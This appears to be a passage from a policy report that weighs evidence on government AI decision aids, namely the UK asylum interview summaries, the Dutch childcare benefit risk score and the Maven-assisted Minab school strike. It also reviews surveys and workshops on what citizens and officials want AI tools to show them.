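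Ministers say that AI summaries save 23 minutes per asylum interview transcript and that caseworkers still read every document. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) argues that these claims are hard to reconcile, because the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. The 23-minute figure comes from a 2024 pilot described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers with summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Those with summaries reported reviewing transcripts 32% faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

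That is slightly overstated, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. Users did describe the summary as a refresher. But the pilot did not measure how much of each transcript they read, so its results don't show whether they read faster or skipped pages.

The summaries in the pilot had no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the tool simple, and some users said the tool saved them less time as a result. A caseworker might have had to search 50 pages to check the date of one arrest. In the laboratory, links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, although most people did not open the links.

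Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists checked them against the department's standards and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the applicants, but it also meant that caseworkers in the pilot used only summaries that had passed the check. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a rollout where most summaries reach caseworkers unchecked. The 23-minute figure also excludes the time the specialists spent.

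The Home Office found that a similar share of decisions met its quality standard in both groups, and concluded that the tool had not affected quality. The pilot was too small to support that conclusion. Reviewers examined only a sample of the decisions. Even if they had examined all 429 logged cases and about half had met the standard, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a tool that caused one decision in twenty to fail the standard could easily have gone unnoticed.

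The Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summaries to find out whether caseworkers relied on them too much. None felt that a summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. But people are poor judges of such influence. The airline pilots, for example, remembered corroborating signals that had never appeared. A randomized test with planted errors would be better evidence. Researchers could leave an important fact out of some summaries of closed cases and count how often draft decisions still mentioned it, without putting any applicant at risk. The same kind of test would suit consultation tools.

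Critics of the tool also rely on pilot figures from small samples. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, report that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the summaries, but the survey had only 26 responses, so this was about six people. Similarly, the 5% who were not confident in the policy search tool were about two people out of 39.

### 203 checks after the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. The figures come originally from the investigation by Open Rights Group, which used six replies to freedom of information requests, two letters from ministers, and ministers' answers to questions from two MPs.

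The 45 failures are 22% of the sample. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the failure rate for all summaries by the same standard was probably between 17% and 28%. A second stage makes the true rate less certain. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of 56 summaries failed this stage, and that its exact procedure is unclear. If the second stage rechecked the doubtful summaries and its results were final, 30 of the 203 summaries failed, or 15%. If it covered only summaries that had not failed the first stage, 75 failed, or 37%.

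Open Rights Group points out that both 22% and 15% are well above the pilot's 9%. The specialists could have applied a stricter standard, so the tool may not have become worse. But the standard is lenient on relevance. Illingworth found that a summary cannot fail because of a poor relevance score, so one could pass even if it described the applicant's journey to the UK at length and gave one line to the reason she fled.

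Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. It bases this share on an estimate of 70,000 cases, which looks high because the queue of undecided claims had fallen below 50,000 the previous November. Even if the true number were half as large, the Home Office would have checked fewer than one summary in 150. The sample is still large enough to estimate a failure rate, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the share checked. But the checks were not enough to protect applicants, because they found only 45 faulty summaries, and at a failure rate of 22% caseworkers would have received thousands.

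No other safeguard seems likely to catch the rest. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. According to Illingworth, the only mandatory quality check covers whether caseworkers read all the evidence and does not cover the summaries. Alsherif and Deen say caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the original. A caseworker can therefore follow the rules by reading the transcript without ever comparing it with the summary she read first.

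The policy search tool gets even less scrutiny. Before the rollout of the summaries, the government said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that specialists were still testing the search tool after its launch. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the testing had stopped by August 2026. Country notes change when governments fall or wars begin, so good results from the first months would not show that the answers are still right.

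### The government's defence and the human baseline

The government's main defence is that people make the decisions. In *Asylum*, a written answer, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, stated that caseworkers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a Home Office spokesperson gave the magazine WIRED a similar answer and added that the department monitors the tools and will publish new evaluations.

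This defence would be convincing if caseworkers had the time and experience to notice what a summary leaves out. Some are well placed because they conducted the interview themselves. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) surveyed decision-makers in July 2025, and 73% said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. Like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, these caseworkers have heard things that the software may omit.

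In other ways their position is worse. Tuckett, the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that about 42% of decision-makers left in a year, typically after 11 months in the job. In the survey, 84% said senior managers put the quantity of work first, and only 2% said quality. These managers may use the 23 minutes to assign more cases rather than allow more time for checks.

The same inspection suggests that many asylum decisions would be poor even without AI. In the year to October 2025, before most caseworkers had the summaries, the inspectors found that 54% of sampled decisions met the department's standard, while the department put the figure at 62%. Reviewers put 6% in the lowest category, which is mainly for decisions with serious errors that were probably wrong. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 22% of summaries that failed, because a caseworker can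 reach a good decision despite a bad summary. To find out whether the tool helps, the Home Office would have to randomly assign cases to caseworkers with and without it, then have reviewers judge the decisions against the full transcripts without knowing which caseworkers had the tool.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, but staff might still use other AI tools. In Tuckett's survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with these cases. The approved search tool at least logs every question, so an auditor can see what a caseworker asked. An authority that withdraws such a tool needs a way to stop staff from switching to one that leaves no record.

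It is also unclear whether the summaries have made the asylum system faster. Since April 2026, the average monthly number of first decisions has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, according to Open Rights Group's analysis, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. The tool could explain this, but so could staff losses or changes in the mix of cases. The pilot measured time saved on one task, which does not necessarily lead to more decisions.

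### What applicants and the public can see

The government does not tell applicants that an AI summarised their interview. Illingworth reports that Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed this in August 2026. In the answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government explains that it has never told applicants about the processes and tools caseworkers use, and that AI has not changed this.

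A summary is not very comparable to other office tools, because it is a new description of the applicant's own evidence, and she is the person best able to correct it. Suppose she described two arrests and the summary mentions one. If the refusal letter states that she was arrested only once, her lawyer can check the transcript and object. But if the letter does not discuss the second arrest, the lawyer may assume that the caseworker read about it and thought it unimportant. The applicant would have noticed the omission if she had seen the summary. Showing it to her would take time and often a translator, but a tool that saves 23 minutes per case could offset some of that.

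The legal opinion that Open Rights Group published in March 2026 similarly argues that both tools create new text instead of indexing the existing evidence, and so may filter out facts that the law requires a caseworker to consider. It also criticises the missing references and the lack of any measurement of how often the search tool is wrong. Users' confidence in the tool does not show how accurate it is. According to Open Rights Group's summary, the opinion concludes that the Home Office's failure to follow the AI Playbook, the government's guidance on AI, is likely to be unlawful.

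A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which is not a court ruling. Part of its argument depends on whether caseworkers read the original documents. Electronic Immigration Network quotes the opinion's warning of "a significant risk" that caseworkers will overlook relevant evidence if they rely on summaries instead. The government replies that caseworkers must read the originals. A court would need evidence of what they do in practice, which the interviews with 11 users do not provide.

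Outsiders have little chance of supplying that evidence. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office assessed the effects on equality and data protection before the pilots began, but Alsherif and Deen could find no published assessment. The department has also kept secret the instructions it gives the summarisation tool. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, the UK's information regulator, decided that the department could lawfully withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots, partly because it concerned the making of government policy. The borders inspectorate may get further, since it can examine case files. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for information while it chooses next year's inspections, but has not said whether it will examine the tools.

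### A Dutch risk score without reasons

An asylum caseworker who doubts a summary can open the transcript. Officials at the Dutch tax authority had less information when they reviewed claims for childcare benefit. A program gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the high-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why a score was high. Not having Dutch nationality was one of the factors that could raise it.

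An official who sees a high score without reasons has to search the file for whatever may be wrong. If she searches long enough, she may find a missing signature in an honest family's file, which will seem to confirm the score. Suppose 20% of families in each of two equally large groups have made a small mistake, and officials review 300 files from the first group and 100 from the second. They will find 60 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. Anyone who looks only at these totals will think families in the first group are three times as likely to break the rules. A program that learns from the totals could then raise that group's scores further.

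Small mistakes could ruin a family because the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. Parents who could not account for a minor part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Many received demands without an adequate explanation and could not obtain their full files, so they did not know what to dispute.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality in the risk scores was unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

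It is hard to tell from the inquiries how much of the harm the score caused. The all-or-nothing rule came from how officials and courts interpreted the law, and investigators selected many families because of the childcare agency they used, whatever their score. If the screen had listed the reasons for a high score, an official could have seen nationality among them and objected, though another might have treated it as a sign of fraud. In either case, officials would still have had to apply the all-or-nothing rule to parents with a missing receipt.

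The authority could have tested the score by also sending officials randomly selected files, without telling them which files had high scores. If officials had found about as many mistakes in the random files, the score would have been useless for finding fraud. If they had found fewer, the authority would still have needed to check whether the extra mistakes in the high-scoring files were fraud or paperwork errors.

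### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

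US forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help choose targets in the campaign. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that the system had recommended the school site.

Less is known about how a person approved the recommendation. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's head, also said that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Neither man addressed the most important questions about the approval there: whether the person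 saw the date of the satellite image, knew that children used the building, or had time to ask.

Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Bloomberg. Erfan adds that the cuts had gutted an office responsible for protecting civilians, and that the military had relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings. Some reports emphasise the software more than others, as in the headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. That article and Erfan's both draw on Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm its account. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and officials who speak before publication may prefer to blame a supplier or a budget cut.

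Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if the officials are right. If an image is several years old, a program that works as designed can recommend a building as a target when it has since become a school. Whether that is a software fault depends on whether the program should have warned the user that the image was old.

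Staff cuts also leave less time for each check, as they would at a child-abuse hotline. If ten analysts had to check 1,000 targets in twelve and a half hours, each analyst would have seven and a half minutes per target. Planners may have had longer for many of the actual targets by preparing them well before the war, but old checks can go out of date.

An interface could make the most obvious of these errors easier to catch by showing the date of the newest image beside each target. If that image is older than a set limit, the interface could block approval until someone obtains a newer one. Unlike a general warning about over-reliance, this would show the person which targets to doubt. It would not help if an analyst or a program had misread a recent image.

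People have made similar mistakes without AI. When US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials blamed both a faulty method of locating the target and databases that still listed the embassy's old address. Supporters of AI targeting can argue that a system which compares more sources would prevent such strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US military AI in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, though changes in the number or type of strikes could also explain the rise.

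One strike is not enough evidence to settle this argument. The Pentagon would have to compare how often strikes hit civilians by mistake with and without Maven, for similar targets and under similar time pressure. It could answer the narrower question about Minab much sooner by publishing what the person who approved the target had on screen.

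## Surveys and interviews: what citizens and officials ask to be shown

The asylum applicants and the Dutch parents had no say in what the authorities showed them. Researchers can ask people in their position, and the officials who handle their cases, what they would want to see. The answers are good evidence of what people will accept and what information they lack, but weaker evidence of what would improve decisions, because people often can't tell how a screen affects them.

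### What citizens expect from government AI

The widest recent survey is by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2025 it questioned representative samples in 33 member countries and five candidate countries. People rated from 0 to 10 their confidence that government agencies using AI in future would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a rating of 6 or more as confident.

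| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| People keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The report calls the 35% of respondents who were not confident of any of these outcomes "very skeptical". But this group includes anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question, as well as anyone who answered 0. About a quarter of the answers to each question were neutral or "don't know", and half of the respondents had only a general idea of what AI is. The OECD warns against treating the results as informed, stable attitudes.

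The survey also measured what people expect rather than what they want. People could doubt that a city will be open about its AI adviser whether they would read every instruction the city gives it or never look. The 34% figure gives the Mill Street council a reason to disclose more, but doesn't show what to disclose.

Only 32% of respondents thought their government was likely to adopt proposals from a public consultation. A tool that summarizes every comment will not restore trust in consultations if the government then ignores the comments.

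Answers become more favourable when people consider a particular tool. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, asked members of the public to assess Magic Notes, an AI tool for social care. According to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025), 74% thought after discussion that its benefits outweighed its risks. Only 13% were satisfied with existing social care, so even a modest tool could seem an improvement. In a separate survey, 86% said it could improve services. "Could improve" is also easier to agree with than "will improve", so the gap between 86% and the OECD's 43% can't be attributed to trust alone.

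Views of AI vary by use, so the November 2024 UK survey described in NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* covered specific applications, such as policing and health care. *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes a trial in which Nesta and the team behind Consult involved the public in assessing the tool.

Some concerns about government AI have little to do with what an interface shows. In a global survey that the consultancy BCG published in July 2026, the most common concern was job losses (32%), just ahead of the accuracy of the AI's decisions (30%).

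### What people wanted from consultation tools in 2023

Before the Department for Transport developed CAT, it commissioned research on whether people would accept AI for analysing consultation responses and drafting replies to letters. For *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023), researchers held three-hour workshops with 71 members of the public in London, Newport and Glasgow. They also interviewed ten citizens who had recently contacted government or answered a consultation, and nine people from transport organisations. At the time of the fieldwork, in July and August 2023, many participants knew AI mainly from frustrating customer-service chatbots.

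Most participants were comfortable with AI analysing responses. Participants were more divided about using it to draft letters, which they thought required empathy. In both cases, their comfort depended on a person checking the output. Of three labels for AI-drafted letters, they preferred the one that gave efficiency as the reason for using AI and added, "It has been fully checked by a human." They found "Developed using AI and reviewed by humans" cold, and disliked "Crafted using AI technology" because it did not mention a person.

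Their preferences were not entirely consistent, since many also suspected that "efficiency" was a euphemism for job cuts. A more serious problem is that the popular label "fully checked" could be false. A department could use it even if its staff spent only seconds on each letter, as Consult's reviewers often did on each response. Some participants worried that officials would trust the AI too much to check its work thoroughly, or would lose the skill to do so. Others replied that officials probably already checked each other's work poorly.

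The people from transport organisations, who had all answered consultations, raised problems that most workshop participants had no reason to know about. They feared that AI might disregard an important point if only one respondent made it. Some also doubted that faster analysis would produce faster decisions, because in their experience ministers delayed decisions when they disliked the results.

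The Department for Transport reports that this research shaped CAT's design and evaluation. Participants suggested comparing the AI's output with people's analysis of the same responses, and the blind evaluation of CAT later did this. They had less influence on how the department checks CAT's output, since a formal review of how CAT labels responses is optional.

The researchers also concluded that neither use of AI was likely to provoke a strong public reaction, because few people write to government departments or answer consultations. So if the department receives no complaints about CAT, that may only mean that few people have noticed it.

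### Who decides, and whether they give reasons

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a survey experiment that Starke and Lünich ran in Germany in 2020, comparing how randomly chosen groups reacted to different descriptions of a decision. Participants saw AI as a less legitimate decision-maker than humans, but the difference shrank when AI supported human decision-makers instead of replacing them. They consistently rejected decisions by AI alone.

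Americans seem to agree, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports a survey from July and August 2026. Respondents came from an online sample with quotas for age, sex, race and region. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but people who take online surveys may still be more at ease with technology than others.

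Respondents preferred AI advisers to automated decisions, but they were judging descriptions. Someone who reads that an official decides with AI support cannot tell whether the official spent an hour on the case or 20 seconds. An authority could therefore satisfy public opinion by adding a reviewer who never corrects anything.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also reports that general information about the ethics of AI barely changed people's trust, and that their existing views on privacy and government predicted it better. Reasons for a particular decision might have more effect. To test this, researchers could tell three groups of residents that the council has closed Mill Street. One group would get no reasons, another the council's actual reasons, and the third a paragraph about "careful consideration of all relevant factors" that contains no reasons. If the empty paragraph increased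 acceptance as much as the real reasons did, acceptance would be a poor measure of the council's explanations.

### Explanations read alone and in groups

Most people affected by a public AI system know little about AI. In *Better Together? The Role of Explanations in Supporting Novices*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues asked 43 such people to judge a system that Austria's employment service had planned to use. It predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work, to help counsellors decide what support to offer. The service put it on hold in 2021 without ever using it on real cases.

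The researchers printed 36 questions and answers on separate sheets, covering the system's data, its calculations, how counsellors would use it, and why the service wanted it. Twelve participants read the sheets alone and 31 read them in eight groups. Everyone answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker, such as whether he could appeal, and said whether the service should use the system.

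People working alone got about three of the four questions right on average, and people in groups got about two. This does not show that discussion reduces understanding, because the people working alone had 20 minutes for the questions instead of 15, and 11 of the 12 had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups.

The discussions changed what people noticed. In one group, a member pointed out that the system gave a woman with a degree who wanted to work in IT a 30% chance of finding a job, while it gave a man with only compulsory schooling who worked as a cleaner a 52% chance. In another group, three of the four members supported the system at first. Then one of them noticed that it favoured men and counted caring duties only against women, and all four ended up opposing it.

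Group discussion could also suppress doubts. In one group of four retired volunteers, three initially opposed the system, but all four voted for it. One said this was "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution". The group had concentrated on the sheets about data and paid little attention to how the system weighted people's characteristics. The other seven groups rejected the system.

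Participants' own ratings did not reliably reflect what they had understood. One participant raised their rating from 1 to 4 out of 5 and got two questions right, while another lowered theirs from 4 to 2 and got three right, perhaps because the sheets had shown them how much they didn't know. A survey that asked only whether an explanation was clear would rank the first participant above the second, even though the second answered more questions correctly.

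The two groups representing job-seekers had the most trouble with the sheets. One member compared them to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context. Another gave up on a question, saying "I'm too stupid for that". If the employment service had tested its explanations only on graduates, it would not have learned that some of the people it planned to score could not use the explanations.

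Participants most often asked for the sheets about context, such as who was responsible for the system and why the service wanted it. They particularly valued learning that job-seekers could not contest its decisions. One person turned against the system partly because the sheets did not explain how tedious it would be for counsellors to disagree with it. This was a fair concern, since counsellors would have had to give a reason each time they changed a score.

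Schmude and colleagues recommend combining the two settings. People could first read alone, when they can concentrate on the numbers, and then discuss what the system would mean for different people. If they wrote down their views before the discussion, an organiser could see whether it had changed their opinions or only how they voted.

### What officials ask for

Employment counsellors in Estonia already use a similar system, OTT, which predicts whether a client will find a job within 180 days and lists the factors that raise or lower the chance. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop with five counsellors, all from the same department. They rarely mentioned OTT's predictions to clients because they could not explain them.

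They designed a version on paper in which clicking on a factor opened a short written explanation and a suggestion for the client. They wanted text because they already saw too many charts, and they wanted explanations to appear only on request. One click would copy the text into the client's action plan. They also asked for a way to add information about a client that the system lacked.

That last request is the easiest to justify. Like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, the counsellors learn things from conversations that are missing from the system's data, and OTT had no place for them to record what they learned.

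The explanations they wanted carry more risk. In one of their examples, a client lives in the countryside without a driving licence, which statistically lowers the chance of finding a job. Beside a suggestion to get a licence, this reads as a claim that getting one would improve the client's chances. But OTT learned only that people with licences find work more often. Those people may also have more money or better health, for example, so a licence might help this client less than the prediction implies. The counsellor could add this guess to the client's official plan with one click.

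The counsellors trusted OTT partly because it usually agreed with them. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the system and the counsellors underestimate the same clients. After the workshop, one counsellor expected to use OTT more, but the workshop could not show whether this would help clients find work.

Policy officials have different needs, which Nesta has studied while developing Policy Atlas, an AI tool that searches research and government reports for policies tried elsewhere. Nesta has an interest in finding demand for its tool, and most of the comments it has published are favourable. In *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, Kanders and the Policy Atlas team (2026) describe interviews in summer 2025, pilots from late 2025, and further interviews with former officials in spring 2026. The pilots have included 40 users at the Department of Health and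 Social Care and ten at the Cabinet Office.

Users valued the tool mostly for finding out quickly what other countries had done. A research officer said that it had saved a lot of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. As with the asylum summaries, the benefit depends on what managers do with the time saved.

In the first interviews, Nesta distinguished analysts, who want to examine the evidence, from hurried policymakers, who want the main results. A former adviser to the prime minister wanted an answer without opening the source. Policymakers also wanted to be certain the evidence was reliable. A tool can't easily satisfy both wishes, because someone who never opens a source has to rely on the tool's description of it.

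An early version of Policy Atlas rated each policy from one to five for strength of evidence and for predicted impact, and gave a short reason and links to sources. But Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an impact scale that runs from one for speculative claims to five for strong causal evidence. A policy with a small but well-proven effect could therefore score five for impact, and a minister short of time could easily mistake this for a large effect. Nesta was still developing tests of the tool's reliability when it described this version.

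### When wishes and behaviour differ

Novices and counsellors both asked for explanations, but in laboratory studies explanations often increased over-reliance, and participants disliked the designs that most reduced it. An authority that chose the interface people liked best could therefore make errors harder to catch.

Judging by the laboratory results, people may also ask for sources they would rarely open. Their request can still be sensible, because one journalist or opposing councillor who opens a link can alert everyone else to an error.

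People also cannot report an influence they did not notice, so the Home Office users' belief that the summaries had not swayed them is weak evidence. Similarly, Policy Atlas users can report that a search saved time, but not which policies it missed. To measure what the tool misses, Nesta planned to repeat some of its earlier evidence reviews with it and compare the results.

Interviews are much better at revealing what people lack. Interviews with five counsellors were enough to show that OTT had nowhere to record missing information, and one job-seeker's remark about court letters showed that the wording needed work. Surveys of representative samples can then show how common a problem is, or whether the public would refuse a system. Even an accurate tool is of little use if officials ignore it or citizens won't give it honest answers.

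For Mill Street, the city could show its closure notice to ten residents who depend on the road and ask each what they would do next. If several cannot say how to appeal, the notice needs rewriting, whatever they think of AI. To choose between two new versions, the city could put a mistake about each reader's circumstances into both and count how many readers of each version find it. Residents' preferences should decide only if both versions work equally well.
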